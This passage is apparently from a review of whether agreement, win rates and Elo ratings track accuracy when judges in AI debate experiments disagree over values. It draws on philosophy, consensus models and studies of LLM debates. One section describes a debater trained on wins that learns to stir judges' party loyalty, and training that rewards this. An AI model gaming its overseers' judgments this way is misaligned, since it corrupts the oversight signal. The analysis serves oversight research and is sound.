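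If each judge has their own correct answer, Maya and Tom can contradict each other and both be right. Kölbel, in *Faultless Disagreement* (2004), calls a disagreement faultless when one person believes a claim, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. His clearest examples are about taste. In one, Olivia thinks Matisse is a better painter than Picasso and Felicity thinks the opposite, although both know the paintings well and have thought about the matter. He also lists moral value as a candidate.

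There is a short argument that either Maya or Tom must be mistaken. If the city should ban cars, Tom believes something untrue, and if it should not, Maya does. Believing something untrue is a mistake, so one of them is mistaken in either case.

A realist can accept this and still explain why neither judge seems at fault. Hu (2020) argues in *The epistemic account of faultless disagreement* that in some of these cases one person has a false belief but both have followed the norms for forming beliefs. Kölbel finds a similar position puzzling, because it is hard to see how a method can be flawless if it leads a fully informed person to a falsehood.

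Someone could also say that Maya and Tom are not contradicting each other, because Maya only means that she prefers a ban and Tom only means that he doesn't. Kölbel objects that people distinguish between what is better and what they prefer. A person who thought on Monday that Matisse was better, and changed their mind by Wednesday after studying some paintings, can say that Monday's belief was false, even though it is still true that they preferred Matisse then.

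His own solution changes the rule about mistakes. A person makes a mistake if they believe something untrue from their own perspective, where a perspective settles which claims count as true. Everyone's perspective gives the same number of chairs in a room, so two people who disagree about the number can't both be right. Perspectives may differ on whether sardines are tasty, but people can still make mistakes about questions like this. In one of Kölbel's examples, a man who has forgotten what a film star looked like misjudges how pretty she was by his own standards. Tom could likewise be wrong about the ban, from his own perspective, because he has misread a bus timetable.

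This creates a problem for experimenters, because they have perspectives too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on relativist views like Kölbel's, any one spectator must regard at most one of two contradictory claims as true. An experimenter who supports the ban and marks the verdicts by what is true from their own perspective will mark Maya right and Tom wrong. The resulting score measures how often judges agree with the experimenter. To find out whether Tom has made a mistake in Kölbel's sense, the experimenter has to mark Tom's verdict by what is true from Tom's perspective.

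### What a fair procedure would settle

The city can't ban cars for Maya and allow them for Tom, so the correct answer might be the one its residents would reach by a fair procedure. Rawls defended this kind of idea for political questions. In his "original position", people choose principles for their society without knowing what place they will have in it. He later argued that followers of different religions and philosophies could accept the same liberal principles for their own reasons. Philosophers call such views constructivist because, under them, a moral claim is true when it follows from a suitably constructed point of view.

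Irving and Askell mention a smaller example in which the correct answer depends on the community. In a trust game, an investor hands money to a trustee, who decides how much to give back. The right amount may be at least half in one community and something else in another. Researchers could find out by asking earlier players how much a trustee *should* return, rather than how much most trustees *do* return.

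For the car ban, the procedure might be an assembly of randomly chosen residents who hear evidence from both sides and vote. If sixty out of a hundred would support the ban, Maya's verdict is accurate and Tom's is not, even if Tom has reasoned perfectly from his own values. Once someone has fixed the group and the procedure, the correct answer is the same for every judge, so there is a single answer to whether a proxy transfers. If suburban commuters also had a vote, the ban might lose, so a proxy could track accuracy for one electorate and not for the other.

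Dancy's comparison with the bomb also applies here. A fair assembly could vote for a ban with no exemption for people who cannot walk, and many would say it had made the wrong decision. Many realists think that constructivists have changed the subject from what is right to what people are committed to. Rawls claimed only the objectivity that politics requires, which may be enough for a city council but would not satisfy a realist.

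### No correct answer

Some philosophers think that nothing could be $c$. Non-cognitivists hold that moral claims express attitudes rather than report facts. A. J. Ayer, whom Kölbel quotes, wrote that "It is impossible to dispute about questions of value". On his view, anything Maya and Tom can still dispute must be a related question of fact. Error theorists, including Mackie, think that people who make moral claims are trying to report facts, but that those facts don't exist.

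If either group is right, whether a proxy tracks accuracy on the ban has no answer for any judge, which is different from finding that the proxy fails. Experimenters could still test whether better debaters leave Maya and Tom with truer beliefs about air pollution, but that would be another experiment on factual questions.

The main difficulty for these views is that people think some moral changes are improvements. Most would say that societies which abolished slavery corrected a mistake rather than merely changed their attitudes. Some non-cognitivists respond that calling a moral claim true is just a way of repeating it. They can then call Maya's verdict accurate, but they are only agreeing with her.

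### One proxy under different criteria

Whether a measure tracks accuracy on value questions can depend heavily on how accuracy is defined. Suppose Maya and Tom judge debates on two-option questions on which they would disagree even after full reflection. Each judge reaches their own reflective answer with probability $a$, which rises from 60% to 80% as the debaters become more persuasive. If accuracy means matching the judge's own reflective answer, the debaters' Elo ratings track it, just as Elo ratings tracked accuracy in Khan and colleagues' experiment.

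Now suppose that every question has one true answer, whoever is judging. On each question, it matches the reflective answer of either Maya or Tom. One judge is right with probability $a$ and the other with probability $1-a$, so their average accuracy is

$$\frac{a + (1-a)}{2} = \frac{1}{2},$$

whatever the value of $a$. The verdicts and the Elo ratings are exactly the same as before, but accuracy no longer rises with the ratings. If the criterion is the vote of an assembly that always sides with Maya, her accuracy rises from 60% to 80% while Tom's falls from 40% to 20%.

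When careful people would all reach the same answer to a question, and that answer is true, the criteria of accuracy agree and the choice between them matters much less. Nobody knows what share of value questions are like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says it is premature to estimate confidently how much moral disagreement would survive ideal conditions, partly because philosophers have not settled what counts as a shortcoming in moral reasoning. Until they do, a researcher who claims that win rates track accuracy on value questions has to specify which criterion they mean and, if the correct answer under it varies between people, whose answer counts.

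## Does disagreement between judges still signal error when their values differ?

If two people add up the same column of figures and get different totals, at least one of them has made a mistake. But Maya and Tom may disagree over the car ban without either being mistaken, because their disagreement comes from their values. A researcher who uses agreement as a proxy for accuracy treats both disagreements as signs of error, so how well the proxy works on value questions depends on how much of the disagreement comes from error.

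### Recovering accuracy from agreement

Suppose two judges answer a question with two options, one of which is correct. Each judge is right with probability $p$, and whether one of them is right has no bearing on whether the other is. They agree if both are right, which has probability $p^2$, or if both are wrong, which has probability $(1-p)^2$. (With only two options, two wrong judges must have picked the same answer.) The probability that they agree is therefore

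$$m = p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

Judges who are right 80% of the time agree 68% of the time, because 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. A researcher who observes only $m$ can work backwards:

$$p = \frac{1+\sqrt{2m-1}}{2}.$$

An agreement rate of 68% is consistent with judges being right either 80% or 20% of the time, so the researcher has to assume that they do better than chance to choose the higher figure. The method is also imprecise near chance, where raising accuracy from 50% to 60% raises agreement only from 50% to 52%.

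The formula assumes that the same answer key applies to every judge, and that judges are equally skilled and make errors independently. Unequal skill matters least, because the formula still gives the pool's average accuracy if a researcher draws pairs at random from a large pool. Differences between questions matter more. Suppose every judge gets the same half of the questions right and guesses on the rest. Judges then agree 75% of the time, and the formula puts their accuracy at 85% when it is actually 75%.

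Errors that judges share can make the estimate much less accurate. Suppose judges are right 90% of the time on half the questions, but only 10% of the time on the other half, which mislead nearly everyone. They agree 82% of the time, so the formula estimates their accuracy at 90%, when it is actually 50%. Debate makes this more likely because all the judges who read a transcript are exposed to whatever is misleading in it.

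When these assumptions roughly hold, agreement can be a very good guide. In *Culture as Consensus*, Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) developed a method for anthropologists to learn what a community believes without knowing the answers beforehand. They tested it on 41 students who answered 40 true-or-false questions of general knowledge. They estimated the share of answers each student knew, excluding lucky guesses, both from the students' agreement with one another and from the answer key. The estimates averaged 54% from agreement and 49% from the key, and the two sets had a correlation of 0.93. By giving more weight to the students who seemed to know more, they also worked out the correct answer to every question but one. The exception was a statement that the star of *Spartacus* was called Burton, which most students wrongly marked as true.

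### Two groups with different values

Now suppose that 60% of a large city's residents share Maya's values, which favour the ban, and 40% share Tom's, which favour keeping cars. Everyone votes in line with their own values 95% of the time, so fidelity is 95%. The share voting for the ban is

$$0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.59.$$

Two residents picked at random agree with probability $0.59^2 + 0.41^2$, or about 52%. A researcher who applied the formula would conclude that residents are right 59% of the time, even though only 5% of their verdicts are mistakes by the standards of the resident who gave them.

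The residents then watch a debate in which the side in favour of the ban falsely claims that new buses will replace every car journey. This makes no difference to people who already supported the ban, but it confuses people with Tom's values so badly that they now vote for the ban half the time.

| | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Residents voting for the ban | 59% | 77% |
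| Random pairs who agree | 52% | 65% |
| Accuracy inferred from agreement | 59% | 77% |
| Fidelity | 95% | 77% |

The researcher sees accuracy rise by 18 percentage points, but fidelity has fallen by 18 points. Their final values are equal only because Tom's group is now evenly split between voting for and against the ban.

The general case shows why the proxy moves the wrong way. Let $w$ be the majority's share of the population, $a$ the majority's fidelity and $b$ the minority's. As long as most people vote with the majority's values, the inferred accuracy $s$ and the overall fidelity $F$ are

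$$s = wa + (1-w)(1-b), \qquad F = wa + (1-w)b.$$

Better judgment in the majority raises both $F$ and $s$, but better judgment in the minority raises $F$ and lowers $s$ by the same amount. If people with Tom's values had at first followed them only 70% of the time because they were confused, and a good debate had raised that to 95%, fidelity would have risen from 85% to 95% while the inferred accuracy fell from 69% to 59%.

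Even if a debate helped both groups equally, the benefit would be hard to detect from agreement between judges. If the debate raised everyone's fidelity from 75% to 95%, agreement would rise only from 50.5% to 51.6%.

As with win rates, the result depends on the criterion. Measured against the decision of an assembly that favours the ban, accuracy did rise from 59% to 77%. But a researcher would need a reason other than the vote itself to think the majority's answer is correct.

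### Measuring agreement within each group

An obvious remedy is to compare Maya only with people who share her values, and Tom only with people who share his. Before the debate, pairs within each group agree 90.5% of the time, and the formula correctly gives 95%. Afterwards, agreement is unchanged in Maya's group but drops to 50% in Tom's, so the researcher can see that something has gone wrong in Tom's group. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, recommend something similar for hand-labelled data. When labellers hold different standards, one option is to measure agreement with a particular community of labellers instead of with a single correct label.

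To do this, the researcher has to find out who shares whose values without looking at the verdicts. Grouping people by their votes would guarantee perfect agreement within each group. A questionnaire before the debate would avoid this circularity, but any sorting errors would then look like judging errors. If one person in ten in Maya's group really holds Tom's values, 86% of the group will vote for the ban, and the formula will give 86% instead of 95%. Narrower groups reduce this problem but leave fewer people to compare, and if values are fine-grained enough, each group will contain only one judge.

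Sorting also can't reveal a mistake that most of a group shares. If the debate had confused Tom's group further, so that only 20% of them voted in line with their values, pairs in the group would have agreed 68% of the time, and the formula would have given an accuracy of 80%. As the group's fidelity falls from 95% to 50% to 20%, its inferred accuracy falls from 95% to 50% and then rises to 80%.

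### Testing for a single answer key

Before relying on agreement, a researcher could check whether the judges seem to share one answer key. The method of Romney and colleagues, which anthropologists now call cultural consensus theory, includes such a check.

The method starts with how often each pair of people gave the same answer. On a two-option question, people who know nothing still match half the time, so the analyst corrects for guessing by replacing the match rate $m_{ij}$ between persons $i$ and $j$ with $2m_{ij}-1$. Let $D_i$, the person's "competence", be the probability that person $i$ knows the answer instead of guessing. If everyone is answering from the same key and their errors are independent, then

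$$2m_{ij} - 1 = D_i D_j.$$

This lets the analyst grade people without an answer key. Suppose the corrected match rates are 0.72 between the first and second person, 0.45 between the first and third, and 0.40 between the second and third. Multiplying the first two rates and dividing by the last gives 0.81, the square of the first person's competence. The first person therefore knows 90% of the answers, the second 80% and the third 50%.

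With more people, there are many more pairs than competences to estimate, so the data can contradict the assumption that there is a single answer key. The analyst finds the list of competences that best reproduces the table of match rates, then looks for a further pattern in what is left over, and so on. The list and each further pattern have eigenvalues, which measure how much of the table they account for. If there is a single key, the first eigenvalue should be several times as large as the second, and every competence on the list should be positive. In the general knowledge test, the first two eigenvalues were 13.95 and 2.71.

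Romney and colleagues also applied the check to interviews from a town in Guatemala, where no answer key existed. When 24 people said which of 27 diseases were contagious, the first pattern accounted for 69% of the variation and the second for 8%, so they seemed to share one set of beliefs. When 23 people said which diseases needed hot or cold remedies, the first two patterns accounted for 23% and 20%, and eleven people had negative values on the first. The researchers wondered whether there were two cultures, each with its own key, but the other twelve people did not share a single key either. A failed check therefore shows that the one-key model is wrong, but not which model should replace it.

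How well the check would detect a difference in values depends on how many questions the difference affects. Suppose the two groups from the car ban example answer a long list of two-option questions, with no chance variation in their answers.

If the groups hold opposite values on every question, the corrected match rate is 0.81 within a group and −0.81 between groups. One list still explains the whole table, with 0.9 for everyone in Maya's group and −0.9 for everyone in Tom's. The first eigenvalue is far larger than the second, and only the negative values show that the judges are divided. If the groups differ on half the questions, the first eigenvalue is only 1.5 times the second, and the test clearly fails.

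If the two groups differ on only one question in ten, however, the first eigenvalue is about nine times the second and every judge's score is positive, so the judges pass the test. The analyst would then treat the majority's answers to the divisive questions as correct and rate the minority as slightly less competent, even though both groups follow their own values equally well. A set of questions about city policy might well produce this pattern, with broad agreement on most questions and a real conflict over cars.

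Lacy and Snodgrass (2016), in *Analyzing Cultural Consensus with Proportional Reduction in Error (PRE)*, offer an alternative to comparing the first two eigenvalues when testing whether the model fits. But the method has limits that no test of fit would remove. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) points out that cultural consensus models need many questions on the same topic. They also assume that the consensus answer is the correct one. That is reasonable for an anthropologist who wants to know what people in the town believe about contagion, but it would be a poor assumption for a doctor who wants to know which diseases are contagious. Romney and colleagues exclude "idiosyncratic preferences" from the model and say that such data need a different kind of model.

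Later versions do not require a single key. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) builds on one that allows several consensus answers, so an analyst could compare Tom with the consensus of people like him. The analyst could group people by their pattern of answers, without the questionnaire. The comparison does not help if the debate has misled most of Tom's group, because the group's consensus will contain the same mistake.

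### Paying judges for honest answers

Some disagreement on value questions arises because people answer carelessly or don't say what they think. Economists usually deal with this by paying people for good answers, but opinions have no answer key to check them against. Paying people for the most popular answer would make the problem worse, because anyone who expected to be in the minority would have a reason to hide their view.

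In 2004 Drazen Prelec proposed a scoring rule, the Bayesian truth serum, to get round this. As Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, explain, everyone gives their own answer and also predicts what percentage of people will give each answer. The score for answer $k$ is

$$\log\frac{x_k}{y_k},$$

where $x_k$ is the share of people who gave that answer and $y_k$ is the geometric mean of the shares they predicted. An answer scores well if it is more common than people expected.

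The rule rewards honesty because people treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. Suppose people with Maya's view predict that 65% of residents will support the ban, and people with Tom's view predict 45%. Maya expects people like Tom to bring the average prediction below the true figure, so she thinks support will be surprisingly common. Tom thinks opposition will be surprisingly common, for the same reason. Each of them therefore expects the honest answer to earn the higher score, whichever side is larger.

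If 59% then vote for the ban, the average prediction is about 56%. Maya's answer gets a small positive score and Tom's a small negative one. Tom has been honest and has made no mistake, and Weaver and Prelec accept that a low score doesn't necessarily mean the person was dishonest. The rule gives people a reason to answer carefully, but the scores don't measure whose verdict was right.

Weaver and Prelec tested the incentive by asking 133 people which of 72 names and terms they recognised. A third of the items were invented. Participants who knew that the top third of scorers would each receive $25 claimed to recognise fewer of the invented items than a control group did, claimed about as many of the real ones, and spent nearly a minute longer on the questionnaire. The effect held even when participants could earn ten cents for each item they claimed to know.

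The theory behind the scoring rule assumes that people have the same prior beliefs, update them by Bayes' rule, and are numerous enough that no individual affects the totals. It also implies that everyone with the same opinion will make the same prediction. Weaver and Prelec doubt that these conditions hold in real surveys. They add that honesty is only one of the game's equilibria, meaning there are other patterns of answers from which nobody would gain by deviating alone. Their results suggest the scoring rule can work anyway. But they could measure honesty only because they knew which items were invented, so using the scoring rule for moral opinions also means extrapolating from a factual test.

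In a debate experiment, the rule might reduce errors that come from inattention. It would do little about errors caused by the false claim that buses will replace every car journey, because a resident who believes the claim and votes for the ban is answering honestly.

Others treat the answer that is more common than predicted as more likely to be true. The blog post *Surprising Popularity* argues that this method could be applied to almost any topic, including the morality of abortion. The method is plausible for factual questions because people who know a little-known fact often realise that most others don't. On the car ban, the result depends on how much support people expect among their neighbours. If both groups had predicted ten points more support, the average prediction would have been 66% and opposition would have been more common than predicted, even though nobody had changed their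 mind about the ban.

### When error and values are mixed

Mistakes and value differences are harder to separate in real data than in these examples. The best evidence on how the two combine comes from research on labelling, in which people sort or grade examples that developers use to train and test AI systems. Developers have traditionally treated disagreement between labellers as noise and removed it, often by majority vote. Some researchers now use "human label variation" to mean disagreement that reflects real ambiguity or differences in perspective. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) notes that most work treats variation as either useful signal or noise, and does not assume in advance which it is.

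The data closest to value questions are preference labels, where people say which of two AI responses is better. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), labellers disagreed on over 30% of the examples in two such datasets, and fewer than a quarter of these disagreements should be attributed to pure error. Counting every disagreement as an error would therefore badly overstate how often the labellers went wrong, although some of them did make mistakes.

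Chew and colleagues tried to separate error from legitimate disagreement in a dataset of 500 pairs of sentences. Four people decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and explained each decision. Two months later, the same people reviewed all the labels and explanations without knowing whose they were. The researchers could then define an error either as a label that departed from the group's consensus or as one whose author later rejected their own reasoning.

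The two definitions gave opposite results on ambiguous items. Compared with other items, the odds that a label departed from the consensus were about nine times as high, while the odds that people later rejected their own labels were about a third lower. Some of the first effect is built in, because the researchers identified ambiguous items from the pattern of labels. Even so, people often stood by answers that a majority vote would have counted as mistakes, on a task that has more to do with logic than with ethics.

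They also propose a test of whether a task has one shared truth or different truths for different people. It measures how much of the variation in reviewers' decisions to accept or reject labels comes from the item, the labeller, the reviewer, and the pairing of labeller and reviewer. If some items are just hard, most of the variation should come from items. If people hold different standards, certain pairs should keep accepting each other's labels. They found some of this pattern and concluded that individual truths fit the task better than one shared truth.

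That conclusion is stronger than the figures support. In Chew and colleagues' ideal case of individual truths, variation between pairs is much greater than variation between items, but in the data the variance between items was about four times the variance between pairs (0.94 against 0.23). The largest component (1.16) came from differences between reviewers, which may only mean that some were stricter than others. Only four people took part. Chew and colleagues describe the results as layered and warn that stable patterns of agreement do not prove that several answers are legitimate. Two labellers may agree because they use the same shortcut or had the same training, and a group may split because some members are experts and others are novices.

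Their design suggests that debate experiments could usefully ask the same judge twice. Suppose each vote in the car ban example is an independent draw with the probabilities given earlier. Before the debate, a resident would repeat their own verdict 90.5% of the time but agree with a random neighbour only 52% of the time. Carelessness alone could not produce such a large gap. After the debate, agreement between residents rises to 65%, but residents repeat their own verdicts less often, 74% of the time on average. A researcher has reason to distrust a rise in agreement between judges when each judge has also become less consistent on average.

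On factual questions, disagreement and error usually go together. Romney and colleagues describe a study by James Boster, who asked Aguaruna people in gardens to name varieties of manioc. The people who agreed most with others also gave the most consistent answers when he asked again.

Retesting also misses some errors. If the false claim about buses had permanently persuaded half of Tom's group, instead of leaving all of them unsure, everyone would still repeat their own verdict about 90% of the time. Asking judges to review their reasons, as the labellers did, might catch some of these errors, but only if the judges had since learned that the claim was false.

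### When the order of speaking changes the answer

Agreement on value questions can also depend on how an experimenter arranges the discussion. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had language models discuss 1,000 everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing the posts that had most divided commenters. The models were GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They could blame the poster, the other people involved, everyone or no one, or ask for more information. The models argued with one another and gave the verdicts themselves, stopping when they agreed or after four rounds.

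In one protocol, the models answered each round simultaneously, then saw each other's answers before the next. GPT-4.1 and Claude agreed in the first round on 66% of the dilemmas and later on another 24.5%, mostly because Claude changed its verdict. Claude changed its first verdict in 28% of the debates and GPT-4.1 in 3%. When GPT-4.1 debated Gemini, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in 0.6% of the debates and Gemini in 41%.

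In the other protocol, the models took turns, so the second could see the first one's verdict before answering. When Claude went first, it and GPT-4.1 agreed in the opening round almost 90% of the time. When GPT-4.1 went first, they agreed only 40% of the time. GPT-4.1 had hardly ever changed its verdict in simultaneous debates, but now it was the most likely to repeat the verdict given just before its own. Sachdeva and van Nuenen estimated that each earlier verdict in the same round multiplied the odds of GPT-4.1 choosing the same one by about nine. For Gemini the figure was about five, and for Claude there was almost no effect.

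A researcher using agreement to estimate accuracy would get three different answers for the same two models and the same dilemmas. With five options, cultural consensus theory's version of the formula converts agreement of 40%, 66% and 90% into accuracies of about 60%, 81% and 95%. None of these estimates is very reliable. The lowest and highest come from models that could see each other's verdicts, which violates the assumption that they judge independently.

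Even the simultaneous first round has a problem, because the models had strong general leanings. When the two were paired, GPT-4.1 cleared the author of blame in 79% of its first verdicts and Claude did so in 56%. Both would have cleared the author in 44% of dilemmas even if their verdicts had been unrelated to each other.

Speaking order also affected the verdicts. When all three models took turns, they reached agreement on virtually every dilemma. When GPT-4.1 spoke first and Claude last, they cleared the post's author in over 70% of cases, but this effect disappeared when Claude spoke second. The posts and models were the same in both orders, so neither the difficulty of the dilemmas nor a difference in values between the models can explain the change.

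Sachdeva and van Nuenen also varied the instructions. Telling the models to value consensus as much as correctness made them change their verdicts more often without making them agree more. Telling them to focus on convincing their opponent made them agree much less. The researchers ran each experiment only once, on models that have since been replaced, so the exact percentages may not apply to current systems. People may also respond differently to speaking order. But anyone comparing agreement across two debate formats would need to rule out effects of this size before treating the format with more agreement as more accurate.

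Models that came to agree on a verdict also came to cite more similar values. Sachdeva and van Nuenen used another model to identify the values that each explanation appealed to, such as personal autonomy or empathy. The overlap between the two models' values rose by 30 to 60% in debates that began with disagreement and ended in consensus, and by 6 to 17% in debates that never reached consensus. The models may have persuaded each other about what mattered, or they may have changed their verdicts and then borrowed reasons to match. The figures don't show which happened, and this is a problem for anyone who wants to measure agreement within groups that share the same values. If researchers sort judges by the values they cite after a debate, a judge that changed its verdict but not its values will be counted as sharing the values of the judges it ended up agreeing with.

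## Does group identity change how judges respond to arguments?

So far, Maya and Tom have disagreed about the car ban because they care about different things. Suppose the city's governing party promises to introduce the ban and the opposition promises to stop it. Maya votes for the governing party and Tom for the opposition. Each now has another reason to keep their position, even though neither has learned anything new about air pollution or changed their mind about freedom. Tom's friends, for example, might question his loyalty if he supported the ban.

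Motivated reasoning is reasoning distorted by a person's wish to reach a particular conclusion. The motive is group identity when the person wants that conclusion because their group holds it. A judge who reasons this way may accept weak arguments for their own side and look hard for faults in strong arguments for the other, without noticing that they are treating the two sides differently.

A simple model shows what this could do to win rates. Suppose each judge votes for their own party's side with probability $\lambda$, and otherwise votes for whichever side argued better. Let $g$ be the share of the audience whose party supports the debater's side, and $s$ the share of votes the debater would win if everyone judged the arguments. The debater's win rate is

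$$W = \lambda g + (1-\lambda)s.$$

If half of all votes follow party loyalty and 80% of the audience belongs to the governing party, which supports the ban, a debater whose arguments for the ban deserve 40% of the votes gets 60%. The win rate mostly measures how well the debater's side matches the audience's party loyalties.

Experimenters can correct for some of this by having the debaters swap sides. Each debater then benefits from the audience's loyalty once and suffers from it once, and the average win rate is $\lambda/2 + (1-\lambda)\bar{s}$, where $\bar{s}$ is the average of $s$ over both sides. If $\lambda = 1/2$, a debater who deserves to win 70% of the time wins 60%, so the better debater still wins more often.

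Swapping sides no longer works if debaters can influence how loyal the judges are. Suppose 20% of votes normally follow party loyalty, but one debater has learned to raise this to 80% when arguing for the ban by reminding judges which party opposes it. Even if both debaters' arguments are equally good, this debater wins 74% of the time when arguing for the ban, which is the popular side, and 44% when arguing against it, an average of 59%. Training that rewards wins would reinforce the trick. On factual questions where each party is right half the time, it would also pull judge accuracy towards 50%.

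If judges vote out of loyalty to their party, agreement between them would depend on how many belong to the same party, and their confidence might measure how strongly they feel about that party. How serious these problems are depends on how often real judges vote this way and whether good arguments still persuade them.

### Reading a table about gun control

The best-known evidence that identity distorts reasoning comes from Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*. They argue that holding a false belief about a political issue usually doesn't harm a person, because one vote won't change the policy, but disagreeing with friends and colleagues can harm them a great deal. A person may therefore benefit from interpreting evidence as their group does, even though everyone would be better off if nobody did.

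To test this, Kahan and colleagues asked 1,111 American adults to interpret a small table of results from a fictional experiment. In one version, the table listed how many patients got better or worse with and without a skin cream. Suppose that 200 patients who used the cream got better and 80 got worse, while 100 who didn't use it got better and 20 got worse. Only 71% of the patients who used the cream improved, compared with 83% of those who didn't. But the cream may look effective to someone who only compares 200 with 80, or 200 with 100. In the study, they likewise chose numbers for which both shortcuts gave the wrong answer.

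The other version used the same numbers as the skin cream version, but its table compared crime in cities that had banned carrying concealed handguns with crime in cities that hadn't. For each topic, the experimenters switched the column headings for some participants, so that the same numbers supported the opposite conclusion. The correct reading of the handgun table therefore might or might not suit a participant's politics.

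Most people (59%) answered incorrectly. People with better number skills did better on the skin cream question, and 75% of the top tenth got it right. Only 57% of the top tenth were right about the handgun ban. On that question, people whose politics suited the correct answer were more likely to give it than those whose politics didn't. The gap was 25 percentage points among people with low number skills and 45 points among people with high number skills. On the skin cream question, there was no meaningful gap between the parties.

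Kahan and colleagues concluded that skilled people read a table properly only when the easy reading threatens their side. If this is right, choosing more capable judges could make a debate experiment worse. Irving and Askell propose looking for people who judge well, which would select for the ability both to find the right conclusion and to defend a chosen one.

This part of the finding has not held up well. Even in the original data, the 20-point difference between the two gaps had a margin of error of 16 points. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) lists one independent team that replicated it, in Australia, six that failed to, and three that got mixed results, including *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021). One of the six failures is *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (Maguire,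 Persson and colleagues, 2022), which tested 1,500 people.

Whether a replication counts as a failure depends partly on how the effect is defined. Stagnaro and colleagues also count *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning* (Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, 2019) as a failure, but Connor's team say they reproduced the effect among 746 Western Europeans asked about immigration. They did not find greater polarisation among the most numerate people. Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, disputes at least one other failure, which its *Getting the Most Out of Replication Studies* uses as an example of how not to evaluate a replication.

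Kahan and Peters suggested that replications might fail because they used small samples of easily recruited volunteers. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore recruited 2,355 people from a nationally representative American panel, after one of the original authors confirmed that the panel was suitable. They preregistered the study, recording their plans before collecting the data. Participants saw the original study's numbers in a table about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxation.

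People were 9.3 points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their political identity, but number skills helped almost equally whether or not it did. On gun control, the pattern was the reverse of the original study's, though not significantly. The gap between answers that suited people's identity and answers that didn't was 19 points among people with below-average number skills and 2 points among people with above-average skills.

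Group identity therefore seems to make people less accurate when the correct answer is unwelcome, without stopping more skilled people from doing better. That would be a much smaller problem for debate than the one Kahan and colleagues described, because more skilled judges would still be more accurate, whatever their politics.

The difficulty of the task may also matter. Lindholm, Isohanni and Svenson (2023), in *Motivated Numeracy*, found that people's first reading of numerical evidence on a polarised topic leaned towards their ideology, but that this bias fell significantly when they saw a simpler version of the problem. An honest debater who told the judge to compare 71% with 83% would simplify the problem in a similar way, which nobody did for Kahan's participants.

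### Loyalty or prior belief?

Someone who misreads a table in their party's favour may be relying on what they already believe about the subject rather than defending the party. A supporter of gun control may believe, from years of reading about it, that handgun bans reduce crime. If a table seems to show the opposite, they may reasonably suspect that they have misread it.

Suppose they think there is an 80% chance that a study like this would find that bans reduce crime. They read the table as showing an increase, but know that they misread such tables 30% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the table really shows an increase is

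$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.7}{0.2 \times 0.7 + 0.8 \times 0.3} \approx 0.37,$$

so they should answer that it shows a decrease. They would be wrong if the experimenter had chosen the headings at random, but they don't know that, and loyalty has played no part in their answer.

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand argue in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* that the standard experimental designs often cannot show that political motives cause bias. People's politics and factual beliefs usually go together, so a design that compares Democrats with Republicans also compares people who expect different results. Even if people's opinions move apart after they see the same evidence, that doesn't prove anyone is being irrational. *Change my view* describes how the opinions of two perfectly rational people can move apart if they start with different beliefs about, for example,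 which sources are reliable.

Stagnaro and colleagues tested the explanation by asking participants what they already believed. People were about 6 points more likely to be right when the answer matched their prior beliefs, but allowing for this only reduced the identity effect from 9.3 points to 8.1. Unless the survey measured prior beliefs badly, most of the effect must have another cause.

*The Fake News Effect (2020)* offers a cleaner test, using messages that would teach a rational person nothing about whether the source is reliable. For example, if someone thinks a crime rate is equally likely to be above or below 5%, a news source's report that it is above 5% gives them no reason to trust the source more or less. If they trust the source more when the report suits their party, their prior beliefs about the crime rate can't explain why.

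The cause matters to an experimenter who wants to improve a debate. Debaters may be able to supply the better evidence that a judge with a mistaken prior belief needs, but a judge who fears losing friends might read the same evidence and not change their mind. Either way, the same debater would win more often in front of one audience than another.

### Do opposed groups respond to the same arguments?

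People whose initial views are far apart can still respond to an argument in the same way. In *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2022) uses randomised experiments to argue that supporters of both American parties update their views in the direction of the information they receive. He finds that backfire, where an argument pushes people further in the opposite direction, is rare or doesn't happen. In an early version of the book, he writes that both groups also update by similar amounts, a pattern he calls persuasion in parallel.

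Northwestern University's *Who is persuasive* (2025) reports more backlash, but still much less backlash than persuasion. More than 3,000 people gave their opinions on immigration, climate or transgender rights on a scale from 0 to 10, then read arguments by other members of the public against those opinions. About 30% of the attempts at persuasion succeeded, and about 11% pushed people the other way.

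This is compatible with the experiments with tables because they measured something different. Kahan and Stagnaro compared how people with different politics read the same evidence, while Coppock measured how far evidence moved people from their initial views. Governing-party voters might rate the car ban at 70 out of 100 and opposition voters at 30. If a good argument adds five points to both ratings, identity still accounts for a 40-point gap but hasn't changed how people responded to the argument.

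In that case, an experimenter would learn more from the change in ratings than from the verdicts. Few people would cross the midpoint after a five-point shift, so a debater could be quite persuasive and hardly win any extra votes. An argument that added ten points would still look better than one that added five, whichever party the judges came from, so an experimenter could compare debaters even with a politically unbalanced audience.

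Parallel persuasion would remove one reason to distrust a proxy, that opposed groups might respond to entirely different things. But a misleading argument could also raise support by five points in both groups, so the more persuasive debater doesn't necessarily have the better answer. These experiments also differ from debate. In one of Coppock's examples, people read an op-ed on a flat tax, whereas judges in a debate get arguments from both sides, so a loyal judge can always find something to agree with.

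### COVID-19 debates with sceptical and mainstream judges

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, by Rahman and colleagues, is the most direct test of whether debate works for judges who start with opposed beliefs. The researchers surveyed 650 Americans and selected 68 as judges. Half the judges held mainstream views on COVID-19, for example that masks and vaccines work, and half were sceptical.

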